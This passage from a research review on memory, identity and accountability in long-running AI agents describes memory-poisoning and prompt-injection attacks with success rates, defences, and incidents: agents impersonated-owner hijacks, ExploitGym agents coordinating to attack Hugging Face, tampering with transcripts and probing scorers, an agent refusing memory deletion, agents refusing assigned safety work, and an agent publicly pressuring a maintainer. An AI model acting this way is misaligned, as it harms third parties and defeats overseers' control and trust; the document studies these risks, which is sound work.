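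Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Misattribution Gap*, tested FIDES, a safeguard that labels untrusted content and restricts what an agent can do with it. FIDES blocked 99 of 101 attacks within a single session, but its labels did not last beyond the session. In 101 of 110 cases, the content entered the next session without its label, and all 101 attacks succeeded.

### How often each stage succeeds

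Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested each stage separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They planted passages in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, then asked an assistant an ordinary question about the document. Some passages were meant to make the assistant save a false fact or preference, such as a liking for a certain brand, and others to make it save an instruction that would later cause a harmful action, such as sending files to a stranger. An AI judge decided whether the saved note preserved the attacker's meaning.

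The table shows the results for assistants that write their own memories. The third column covers harmful instructions that were already in the context window during a related task. The last column comes from a separate analysis that followed the same planted instructions through all three stages.

| Model | Saved a false preference | Saved a harmful instruction | Acted on a harmful instruction in context | Passed all three stages |
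|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% | 66% |

It is easy to misread the first and third columns. GPT-5.5's 99.8% is for preferences, so multiplying it by the 79% for harmful actions would give a meaningless number. The 60% to 89% in the third column leaves out every attack that failed at an earlier stage. To get an overall rate, all three figures have to come from the same cases. For GPT-5.5 and harmful instructions, with a later task on a related subject, they were

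79% saved × 98.7% retrieved × 83.3% acted on ≈ 65%

When the later task had nothing to do with the planted instruction, they were

85% × 20% × 11.8% ≈ 2%

An attacker who wants to influence purchases therefore does best by planting a note about purchasing, which is also the kind of note a purchasing agent has most reason to keep.

The result for unrelated tasks depends heavily on how the software searches memory. In the calculation above, a second AI model chose which memories were relevant. Software that always returns the notes closest in meaning, however distant they are, returned the harmful instructions for nearly every unrelated task. Using it would raise GPT-5.5's overall rate from 2% to about 10%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly reports that, across several systems, saving a lot and searching widely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more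 opportunities.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much safer, mainly because it rarely saved harmful instructions. It was also the least likely to act on one already in its context window, although it still did so in 60% of related tasks. In the analysis of all three stages, only three of its 100 related test cases got past the first stage. It acted on the planted instruction in all three, but three cases are too few to estimate a rate.

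These percentages cover only cases where the agent had already opened the malicious document, and Pulipaka and colleagues had refined their passages over many rounds. A cruder attack, which put the false information in a made-up user review, got GPT-5.5 to save a false preference 4% of the time and Gemini 62% of the time. The researchers also tried some of their passages on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each assistant saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. This shows that the attack works on real products, but it is not a fair estimate of the success rate, because those passages had already worked in the laboratory.

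When Claude did not save a planted passage, it often told the user why. GPT-5.5 and Kimi sometimes recognised the trick in their private reasoning but answered the question without mentioning it. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would keep dealing with Supplier C, and the firm would not know that the supplier had tried to plant a memory.

### Notes that renew themselves, and notes that look harmless

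A planted note can also drop out of memory before it does any damage. Yang and colleagues designed attacks to prevent this and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some of their agents remembered only recent material. For these agents, the planted text included an instruction to revisit the attacker's page before doing anything else, and each visit put a fresh copy in memory. Ordinary injections disappeared once the memory filled, but this one remained after more than 20 rounds.

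For agents with a searchable archive, Yang and colleagues spread the planted text across many differently worded entries so that searches on unrelated subjects would find it. About 23 of the 50 entries that a typical search returned were malicious. However, the agents went through 300 rounds of tasks that sent them to the attacker's site, which makes this result less worrying. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that the attack depends on storing the same content hundreds of times, which a memory system could prevent by removing duplicates. Summarising also weakened the attack, which succeeded about 77% of the time when agents stored their history word for word and at most about 15% of the time when they stored only lessons drawn from it.

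*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases with three kinds of planted memory. The simplest is a single false note, such as a wrong payment address for a supplier. The second kind splits the falsehood into several notes that look harmless on their own. One might record that the supplier has two payment addresses, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give the newer address. The third kind is a dormant note, which has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a month-end report.

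The planted memories changed the answers of ten undefended models in 63% of cases on average. GPT-5 had the highest rate, at 67%. The same models answered about 94% of the questions correctly when nobody had tampered with their memories, so a firm that checked only ordinary performance would have no reason to suspect a problem. Planted content did more damage when it came from tools or other agents than when the user typed it.

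### Blaming the wrong party

When an agent misbehaves, its developer usually tests the model and retrains it. If a planted memory caused the misconduct, the retrained model will read the same memory and do the same thing.

Ahad and colleagues studied this problem with three agents that prepared financial and medical reports from a shared store of documents. When someone uploaded a document that read like an official policy and contained nothing that looked like an attack, the agents started including customer or patient numbers that the real rules prohibited. When the researchers reduced five such documents to blunt orders, one safety classifier caught four of them.

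The detailed results in *The Misattribution Gap* are more mixed than its abstract, which says that four classifiers detected nothing and that the attribution system attributed all 64 failures it examined to the model. Two of the classifiers, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, flagged nothing, even though AprielGuard's training had covered memory poisoning. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the finished reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of them and 14% of the uploaded documents. Ahad and colleagues tried three existing methods of finding the cause of a failure. One attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third was inconclusive every time.

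The methods were poor at finding the real cause, but only one was consistently wrong. Evidence of the cause was often available in the main model's reasoning, which explicitly cited the planted document as its authority for 59 of the 65 documents that got past the two specialised classifiers. A person who read that reasoning and asked who had uploaded the document would have had a good lead.

Ahad and colleagues prove that an agent with a poisoned memory and a misaligned agent with a clean one can leave identical logs, so an auditor who studies only the logs and the model may be unable to tell them apart. The auditor can still run experiments, as Ahad and colleagues did. They deleted stored documents one at a time, starting with those that searches returned most often, and reran the task until the misconduct stopped. This method identified the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks and raised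 no false alarms in 14 harmless cases. In the three attacks it missed, one of the models kept including patient numbers after the document was deleted, apparently because of earlier reports in the store.

Misidentifying the cause also undermines the incentives described earlier. Suppose the firm discovers the advance payment to Supplier C and ends the operator's contract. The agent learns nothing from the penalty, because it was following what it took to be the firm's policy. Supplier C keeps the money, and a successor given the old agent's notes may pay Supplier C as well.

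Penalising the operator still makes sense if the operator could have protected the memory and didn't bother. But if it could not have prevented the attack, the penalty makes honesty less valuable. In the kickback example, honest work earned 10 a week, a kickback was worth 60, and d was 0.9. If there is a chance q each week that an outsider's attack will get an honest operator dismissed, its honest income is worth

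10/(1 − 0.9(1 − q))

That is 100 when q is zero, 69 when q is 5%, and about 53 when q is 10%. When q is above roughly 7%, the operator does better by taking the kickback.

A rival might exploit the confusion by planting a memory to get a good operator dismissed, and an operator that had taken a kickback might blame a nonexistent attacker. To settle the matter, the firm needs a record of the note's origin that the operator cannot edit. Then it can act against Supplier C, which has a marketplace account and future sales to lose.

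### Checking notes before the agent saves or uses them

Gao and colleagues compared a dozen defences. This table gives the share of cases in which planted memories still changed the answer:

| Defence | Single false note | Split across several notes | Dormant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Favour notes from reliable sources when searching | 44% | 17% | 72% |
| Check consistency with existing memory before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% |
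| Several defences together | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Checking a note before saving it works well when the note is plainly wrong. It is less effective against split and dormant notes, because nothing in them looks harmful when they are saved. Favouring reliable sources does little against single notes but helps against split ones, probably because the attack fails if the search misses any of the pieces. None of these defences noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary questions. Every defence was tested on the same cases, so the results don't show what would happen if attackers knew which defence they faced.

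A more basic limit of checks on wording is that they can miss plain false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted such statements in the memory of Aegis, an open-source system made by Karunanidhi's company. For example, one gave the user's number of playlists on a music service as 15 instead of 20. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of questions the agent answered correctly from 85% to 30%. The system's four-stage screening catches 83% of hidden instructions, but it let through all 360 false statements.

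A stricter filter would not have solved this, because a false bank account number looks just like a true one, and only checking with the supplier can tell them apart. Karunanidhi also did not try to adapt the statements to the defence, so a determined attacker could do more damage.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who could adapt. They added instructions warning the assistants about saving memories from outside documents, then reran the search for effective passages with the warnings in place. Their best-worded warning cut the rate at which Kimi saved false preferences from 95% to 6%, but the adapted attack raised it again to 65%. The adapted attack also raised GPT-5.5's rate from 1% to 15%. Combining the warning with a label marking outside documents as untrusted held up better for these two models, keeping both rates at or below about 3%. DeepSeek V4 Pro still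 saved more than half of the false preferences under the combined defence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved almost none under either defence. A firm that relies on such warnings therefore has to test them with the model it uses, and test them again whenever the operator changes the model.

### Tracing where each note came from

Software can record who supplied a note instead of judging what it says. Ahad and colleagues permanently labelled every document that came from outside. Before an agent read a labelled document, the software removed instructions about what to include in a report. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks in the setting where FIDES had lost most of its labels. They acknowledge that the defence could fail if an attacker reworded the instructions so that the software didn't recognise them, or if an agent summarised the document and saved the summary as its own work,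 without the label.

The second weakness matters for any agent that condenses its experience into lessons. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tries to fix it by permanently tying what a memory entry can authorise to the entry's original source. In a test with eight models, this design blocked all 1,152 runs of four published attacks, while an undefended agent did what the attacker wanted in 38% of them. Both agents completed the same number of ordinary tasks. When the researchers removed the link to the source, attacks succeeded again. However, other researchers had devised the four attacks for other systems, so the test did not include an attacker trying to beat this design.

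Knowing a note's source helps only if the software uses that information well. Aegis ranks each note by a score that combines its similarity to the question with the trustworthiness of its source. At the default setting, a trusted source could make up for a difference in similarity of at most 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 by using the same words as the question, so the ranking had no measurable effect. When Karunanidhi gave the source more weight, accuracy recovered to 70% in the case where the true answers came from trusted sources. When they came from untrusted sources, the system never retrieved them and accuracy fell to 4%.

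A purchasing agent would often be in the second situation, because quotes, delivery dates and invoices all come from suppliers. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a fixed share of the search results for each kind of source instead of lowering the scores of untrusted sources, but has not built this.

Which agents' searches return a document can also reveal an attack. In Ahad and colleagues' system, a genuine policy document usually came up for only one of the three agents, while a planted one had to come up for all three to do its full damage. The researchers wrote 25 variations designed to avoid this pattern, and none both escaped detection and still worked. An attacker could get around the detector by planting several narrow documents, one for each agent, but the researchers did not test this.

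### Keeping the damage to one user

If employees share an agent's memory, one person's mistake can harm everyone. In a scenario that Yang and colleagues describe, a support agent reads a malicious web page while solving one employee's problem, and days later leaks confidential details from another employee's. Separate memories would have confined the damage to the first employee, but would not have protected that employee. Firms also have a reason to share memory, since they usually want all their buyers to benefit when one discovers that a supplier is unreliable.

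The firm also has to clean up after an attack. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which some of an agent's old procedures were harmful and the agent learned new procedures from the old ones. Deleting the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, but not all. This is another reason to record where each entry came from, because otherwise nobody can find the entries derived from harmful ones.

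### Machine-checked limits on what a memory can do

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) assumes that outsiders will get false content into memory and limits what that content can do. The system uses two AI models. The first plans the work and uses tools, but sees only a placeholder for unapproved outside content. The second can read that content but has no tools. When the first model needs a stored value, such as a bank account number, a gate displays the exact value and its source, and a person or another AI model approves or rejects it.

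Jiang and colleagues proved two properties of this design in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. First, a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, receives only details that the user typed or that the gate approved for that tool. Second, outside content can influence the first model only through what the gate displays. The proofs cover every possible attack on a single user's memory, including attacks by someone who knows the design, so within their assumptions they are stronger evidence than any test. No attack succeeded on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that stay dormant until a later session, even when small AI models did the approving.

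The proofs assume that whoever approves a value is right to do so, so an attacker only has to fool the approver, perhaps with an account number that looks much like the real one. An approval also covers every later use of that value with the same tool. A manager who approves Supplier C's bank account for one invoice has also approved it for later payments, whatever their purpose.

PerMIT can let users share approvals so that fewer are needed. Once enough users have approved an entry, everyone else can use it without checking it. In trials with up to 90 AI agents, none of the false entries that the researchers injected directly got enough approvals to be shared this way. If the approvers all run on the same model, though, they may all approve the same false entry.

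## Observation: long-running agents in live use and in reported incidents

Researchers running an experiment decide what an agent remembers and whom it deals with. In live use, owners change the settings, strangers send messages, and agents find storage that nobody meant them to share. Records of live use can therefore show which problems arise without researchers setting them up, but they rarely show how often those problems occur.

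### How supervision changes as users gain experience

The broadest evidence on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions. Some came from Claude Code, which asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned it on in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%.

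Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

If so, experienced users will catch different things, though they may not be supervising less. The most common reasons for interrupting were that the agent needed technical context or a correction (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Someone watching for visible trouble would stop a purchasing agent that kept reloading the same page, but would have no reason to stop one that paid Supplier A 100 without looking for the quote of 90.

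The figures may also partly reflect which people become experienced users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much each one changed.

Users seem to place their trust partly in the product's name. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic suggests this was partly because heavy users were coming to trust the tool. If so, users were carrying their trust from one model to the next under the same product name, although an old model's record is a poorer guide to how a new one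 will behave. Most turns were much shorter, with a median of about 45 seconds, and the longest ones have become somewhat shorter since mid-January.

Anthropic also looked at individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. Claude Code also showed some caution itself, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest.

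Claude made these classifications and could not see checks that customers carried out elsewhere. The study also doesn't separate agents with persistent memory from those without, so it cannot show whether people check an agent less once it remembers them.

### Live agents under pressure from strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers test six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to a Discord server, and permission to edit its own memory and instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it, but most of the researchers' attacks came from people other than the owner. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches.

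Memory was central to one incident. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special rules. Under the rules for one holiday, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent one of them a manipulative email. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people on it from the server, including members of the research team. Ash also shared the constitution with another agent without being asked.

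Checking the note when Ash saved it would not have helped, because the document was still harmless then. This makes the attack harder to stop than most of the planted-note attacks described earlier, in which the text stays the same after the agent saves it. But the researcher also reminded Ash to check the constitution for what day it was, so the case does not show that Ash would have followed the new rules unprompted.

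In another case, an outsider changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where Ash was already treating this person as suspicious, it compared their permanent user ID with the owner's and refused to cooperate. The outsider then opened a private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the display name as proof of identity. It followed the outsider's instructions to wipe the files that held its memory and personality, take a new name and reassign administrative access.

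A little more memory would have made Ash safer here. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent has it in every channel. Reputation theory is about whether others can recognise the agent, but the agent also has to recognise its principal. Otherwise, a stranger can give it orders, and the real owner may have to answer for them.

A third case concerns what an agent does when someone wants it to forget. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them confronted it and rejected each remedy it offered as inadequate. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but its current session still contained the whole conversation. When another researcher noticed, Ash accurately explained the difference between its memory files and its session, but this sounded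 like an excuse. It then promised to leave the server and stopped helping other people until its owner told it to stay.

Ash refused one demand, to delete its entire memory file. It said it could not accept forgiveness on condition that it "cease existing as a coherent agent". Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agent treated the continuity of its identity as non-negotiable. But Ash gave up the same file, along with its other files, when it believed its owner was asking. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence that it had a lasting aim to preserve itself. The refusal could equally reflect a view about who was entitled to make the request.

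Continuous operation caused a different problem. A researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time, and they kept going for at least nine days. In that time they used only about 60,000 tokens, but they designed a procedure for coordinating agents that nobody had requested. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. In a separate test, an outsider asked the two Claude agents to remember all their conversations with her. Each opened a file for her that grew with every exchange, and neither told the owner.

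Agents also resisted many attacks, sometimes by helping each other. One warned another that a researcher was manipulating it, and the two agreed on a safety policy. So the channels that let Ash pass on a corrupted constitution also let agents warn each other.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failures and say they did not try to estimate failure rates. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the team did not document every failed attempt. All three main cases involve Ash, which ran on Kimi, and nobody tested the Claude agents with the same sequence. The agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to, and their scheduled jobs often failed to run. The study is therefore more informative about agents under attack than about agents left alone for months.

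### A message board that outlasted its users

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task.

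OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found that it could leave messages there, and asked for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the test would score them.

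Each agent's run ended when its budget ran out, but the projects continued because agents wrote down what they had learned. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a far larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, which the newcomer used to avoid repeating an inspection. The newcomer called the founder its predecessor and went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

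Some agents contributed to the board after their runs ended by leaving behind small programs that would report when the scoring software started to check their answers. No agent could observe this checking during its own run.

This was possible because the agents shared a board, which served as a persistent memory for all of them even though none could recall an earlier session. If a firm turns off its agents' memory feature, they could still carry information between sessions through a shared folder, cache or mailbox.

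Deleting the messages did not stop agents from leaving new ones. Agents had been using an earlier board in June. An outage on 4 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 6 July it replaced the store, which erased everything on that board. Experiments restarted on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were leaving messages for each other again. As the theory of resets suggested, whatever prompted the first note can prompt another. Training may also have built the habit into the weights, because OpenAI has said that agents used unauthorised boards during training from May onwards.

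The incident is only partly an example of goal carry-over. Agents with impossible tasks were typically already looking for ways to cheat when they found the board, so the aim of cheating did not spread through it. But the plan to attack Hugging Face did spread through the board. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined, and agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Only three to six appear to have considered alerting a person, and none tried.

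A stored plan can therefore change what later sessions do even if they already share the plan's aim. But an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The trained agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, agents without that training might have been less willing to join.

Agents also adopted lasting names. They chose these themselves, but anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically so that readers could confirm that two messages had the same author. At least 19 agents published the keys needed for this, and agents posted 429 signed messages by the end of that day. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice. The names helped agents coordinate, but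 there is little sign that they deterred misbehavior, since an agent's name was useless to it after its run ended.

The agents also tried to change the record of their own conduct because they believed that the scorer would read a full transcript and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted as tests. The investigators found no case of an agent erasing an earlier entry.

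### Agents with little left to lose

Much of the agents' research required an agent to risk crashing its own run or destroying the program it was supposed to break into. The agent that coordinated much of the work assigned others to find agents with little budget left and recruit them for these experiments. One recruiter reminded a reluctant agent that it had already spoiled its own chance of scoring, said the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to honour its commitment. The reluctant agent had wanted to wait two hours, but it apparently went ahead.

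The theory of last periods predicts misconduct towards the principal. It also predicts that agents near the end will stop doing favours for each other, because nobody can repay them. The observed misconduct weakly fits the theory, since agents with plenty of budget cheated too. The prediction about favours does not fit, because agents about to finish did some of the most generous things on the board.

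One explanation is that the favours cost them almost nothing. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and an experiment would end its run but has a 1% chance of helping 300 others to pass. The experiment would produce three extra passes on average. An agent that cares only about its own score refuses, because it would give up a 2% chance for nothing. But if it gives each of the others just 1% of the weight it gives itself, it compares

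0.01 × 3 = 0.03

with 0.02, and agrees. An agent convinced that its own chance is zero does not even need that much concern for others. Recruiters who approached agents near the end of their budgets were therefore asking those with least to lose.

Other cases are harder to explain this way. One agent still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it. Others urged it to sacrifice itself, and it agreed after reasoning that its own prospects might already be close to zero. Some agents risked their own scores to leave behind a program whose report they would never see, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic. But concern for the group had limits, and the agent that invented these programs removed its own program minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

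Shared weights may also matter. Almost all the agents ran on one of two models. Unlike a person in the last week of a job, a recruiter was therefore usually appealing to a copy of itself, with the same training and often the same problem.

The practical worry for a firm is that an agent may continue to have influence after its session ends. A purchasing agent could neglect its last order of the day to prepare something useful for tomorrow's session. A list of delivery dates would be harmless, but the agents at OpenAI left tools for cheating.

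### What the investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. So there is little doubt that the board existed and grew quickly, or that work passed from one agent to another.

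The investigators could say less about why the agents acted as they did. The transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. It made errors that they caught only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that this may have made the agents seem better coordinated or better intentioned than they were. For example, the model labeled 97 of 100 agents as joining the attack partly to learn about the scorer and 21 as wanting to help their peers, but nobody checked these labels in detail.

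They also could not run experiments on the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the participants. Nobody can say how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face anyway unless someone gives the same agents the same tasks without the board.

The numbers also do not measure how often agents misbehave. The investigators say OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents, which means at least 20,000, so no more than about 6% joined the board. But many of the others may never have found it. Among the agents that did find it, the rate of joining the attack was very high, but most of them had impossible tasks and ran on a model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Neither figure would apply to agents doing ordinary office work. The agreed scope of the investigation did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour.

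OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say they have noted any omission important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage those companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions.

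### Reluctance in a shared notebook

Shared storage can spread caution as well as misconduct. For a safety experiment, Anthropic assigned several Claude agents to create training data that would look harmless to automated checks but make another model misaligned, so that researchers could study the danger. According to *Automated Scores Kept Climbing, Until Someone Opened the Notebook Three Days Later* (2026), the agents shared one notebook and sent their data to an automated scoring system. Researchers seldom dealt with the agents directly and mostly followed their scores, data and summaries.

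Agents refused the task after one recorded its discomfort in the notebook. One agent reasoned that the task amounted to getting dangerous data past safety monitoring. According to Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's August risk report, the refusal was partial, and the agents would still improve existing methods but would not invent new ones. Anthropic discovered the refusal three days later, when someone read the notebook.

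The notebook was the only obvious way for the agents to communicate, so shared storage probably helped the reluctance to spread. But the agents also had the same model and assignment, and each might have objected eventually without reading another agent's note. Anthropic could test this by giving half the agents private notebooks and counting how many in each group declined the same work.

Conditions for human oversight were fairly good here, because the agents wrote their objection in plain language where the researchers could read it. The researchers still missed it for three days, because they were watching other measures and the agents kept producing work. A firm that judged its purchasing agent only by the number of orders completed could miss a similar change.

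It is less clear whether the agents did anything wrong. Anthropic had asked for something that would be dangerous in other hands, and Mowshowitz questions whether the company should want a model to agree readily to such requests. He is more concerned about an agent that holds back effort without telling anyone. He suspects the company's process was more at fault than the model's alignment.

The same risk report describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and leftover instructions caused these to run without permission checks or monitoring. One agent drew attention when it deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident. The failure required no attack or harmful goal, because the instructions were still in effect after the situation they were meant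 for had ended.

### Three public episodes

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update, active for about 16 hours, that had made Grok prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones. Mallen treats this as a partial example of misalignment spreading after release. Grok had no private memory that could explain the behaviour, but it could read public posts, which soon included reactions to its own replies, so the site may have acted as a shared memory. The update also included an instruction not to worry about giving offence, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the instructions and how much from the posts.

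In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent looked up his past work on the project and used it in a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. As in the blackmail tests, an agent put pressure on a person who had blocked its goal, but this agent used public information rather than information gathered over months.

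A lasting identity mattered more than memory in this case. The agent had an account and a blog under its own name, which gave it an apparent grievance and somewhere to publish it. But the name did little to restrain the agent, because outsiders did not know who ran it and the operator could open another account if this one lost its reputation. Outsiders also could not tell how far the operator's instructions had encouraged the attack, so the case is poor evidence of what an agent would do without encouragement.

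The third episode concerns attachment to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users objected that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again despite protests, and said that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some people described losing the model as losing a friend or partner.

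This resembles the theory of entrenchment, in which an agent becomes hard to replace, but the usual mechanism, the loss of saved memories, was missing. ChatGPT keeps memories with the user's account, so a new model could still use what the old one had saved. People missed the old model's manner, which came from its weights. Their protests delayed its retirement, but there was no sign that the model had planned for them. The protests came from the most attached users, so they are weak evidence of how a typical customer feels when a model changes.

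### Why nobody can count these incidents

The number of reported incidents does not show how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that excludes tests designed to provoke misconduct, used an AI agent to search public documents and found 21 incidents in Anthropic's recent system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's count is much more likely to be higher because it publishes more about its agents than because they misbehave seven times as often. The system card for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, supplied 13 of the cases. The catalogue also warns that companies may have missed or withheld far more serious incidents.

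Incidents are also easier to find when they cause obvious disruption. OpenAI investigated its agents after they caused an outage, and Anthropic found the unmonitored ones after they deleted other people's work. A purchasing agent that overpaid by a small amount each week would cause no such disruption. Reported cases therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous failures, and the proportions involving memory, identity and shared storage may also be misleading.

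To estimate the rate of serious misconduct, a company would have to draw sessions at random, including those where nothing seemed wrong, and check each one against an outside record. It would also have to note whether the agent could read anything from earlier sessions or from other agents. Suppose it checked 3,000 sessions with memory and 3,000 without, and found no serious misconduct in either group. The true rate in each could still be as high as about one in 1,000, or about one serious incident a day for a company running 1,000 sessions a day.

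## Comparison of designs: keeping the record while limiting the memory

A firm can decide separately what its purchasing agent remembers, what name the agent trades under and who answers for its mistakes. The table compares five combinations. To isolate the effect of the agent's own notes, we assume that an agent with private memory has the same marketplace account and outside record as one without.

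| Arrangement | Can future income discipline conduct? | Who bears the penalty | Goal carry-over | Leverage | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory and no lasting name | No | Nobody, once the firm has paid | Low | Low | Low between sessions |
| Lasting name and outside record, no private memory | Yes, if new names are costly and checks catch enough | The operator, through its account | Low | Low | Low for the agent, but outsiders can corrupt the record |
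| Private memory with regular resets | Yes, on the same conditions | The operator, through its account | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Full private memory | Less and less, as the agent becomes costly to replace | The operator, if the firm is still willing to drop it | High | High | High |
| Accountable operator behind replaceable agents | Yes, most reliably | A company with assets and legal liability | Depends on the notes each agent inherits | Low for the agents, higher for the operator | Depends on the notes each agent inherits |

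These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The leverage ratings are the least certain, because the experiments mostly gave agents damaging information instead of testing whether they would collect it over months.

An agent with no memory and no name is hard to corrupt for long, but its operator can cheat and come back the next day under another account. The firm therefore has to protect itself before it pays. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for holding payments on a blockchain until the work is finished. The client deposits the money, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator releases the payment or refunds it. This protects the firm if the work never arrives. It does little if the agent places an order at 100 when a rival supplier was charging 90, because an evaluator who sees only the goods and the invoice knows no more than the firm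 does.

A lasting name and an outside record give the operator a reason to refuse kickbacks, whatever the agent remembers. Private notes make the agent better at its job, but they also create a risk that old goals will carry over into new tasks or that someone will poison the notes. Over time, the notes also weaken the operator's incentive by making the agent harder to replace.

An accountable operator is a company that signs the contract in its own name and can change the agents that do the work. It cannot clear its record by opening a new marketplace account, and a court can seize its assets. The firm that hires it can also ask for a different agent without losing a good supplier. But the operator has a memory of its own. If its staff know that the firm's reviewer never opens small orders, they can put that in the next agent's instructions, so replacing the agent every week would not help.

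### A design that combines them

The most promising design combines an accountable operator, an external record of what its agents do, and agents that retain very little memory. The firm has to hold the storage, because an operator that held it could keep whatever it wanted.

At the start of each session, the firm's software would load the agent's instructions, the open orders and a short file of confirmed facts, such as each supplier's bank account and usual delivery time. The agent could read this file but not change it. During the session, the software would copy every quote, message and invoice into the outside record. At the end, the agent could propose additions to the file, and a person or a second AI model would check them against the documents. The reviewer could approve "Supplier A delivered on 14 March" but not "Protect this relationship", which no document could confirm.

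Recording the quotes matters as much as recording the purchases, because a log with only one quote shows that the agent didn't look very hard.

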